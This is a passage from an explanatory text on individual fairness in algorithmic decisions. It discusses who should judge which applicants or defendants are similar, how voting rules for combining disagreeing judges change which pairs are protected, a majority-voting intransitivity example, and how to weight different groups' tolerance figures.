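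No kind of judge is best for the whole task. Experts could explain the records, affected people could add what the records omit, and a panel drawn from the public could decide which differences should count. More fundamentally, Binns asks whether the organisation that uses the system should have the power to choose the assumptions, or to make such decisions by algorithm at all. He thinks some organisations may conclude that they shouldn't use an algorithm.

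### Combining answers that disagree

Judges can disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different values. A regulator could partly tell which by asking each judge about the same pair twice. If judges often change their answers, collecting more answers per pair should reduce the errors. If their answers are stable but conflict, combining them is more like holding a vote than correcting errors.

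The voting rule then makes a large difference. Suppose five randomly chosen people judge whether two applicants are similar. The table gives the chance that the pair is linked if 70% of the public would call the applicants similar, and if only 20% would.

| Rule for creating a link | 70% would say yes | 20% would say yes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one yes | 99.8% | 67% |
| A majority says yes | 84% | 6% |
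| All five say yes | 17% | 0.03% |

The first rule protects the most pairs, but it gives the lender the least freedom and can connect people whom almost everyone considers different. Requiring all five to agree lets one judge remove a pair's protection. Weighting violations by support, as Jung and colleagues do, gives a minority view some weight, but a lender allowed a limited amount of violation can choose to violate the constraints that few people support.

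Majority voting can also produce a result that no judge would accept. Suppose three judges each sort A, B and C into classes consistently. The first puts A and B together and C apart, the second puts B and C together and A apart, and the third puts all three together. A majority calls A and B similar, and a majority calls B and C similar, but only the third judge thinks A and C belong together. If similar people must get exactly the same treatment, the lender has to treat A and C alike even though two of the three judges put them in different classes. The judges could avoid this by voting on ways to sort everyone instead of on each pair, but the number of possible sortings grows quickly, from 52 for five people to 115,975 for ten.

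A regulator also has to decide how much weight each group of judges gets. Weighting Shah's two median acceptable gaps equally (0.039 among black respondents and 0.063 among white respondents) gives a tolerance of 0.051. Weighting them by population share, in a population with nine white people for every black person, would give about 0.061, close to the white respondents' median. Applying the stricter figure of 0.039 to everyone would protect defendants more but leave the risk model less room to distinguish between them.
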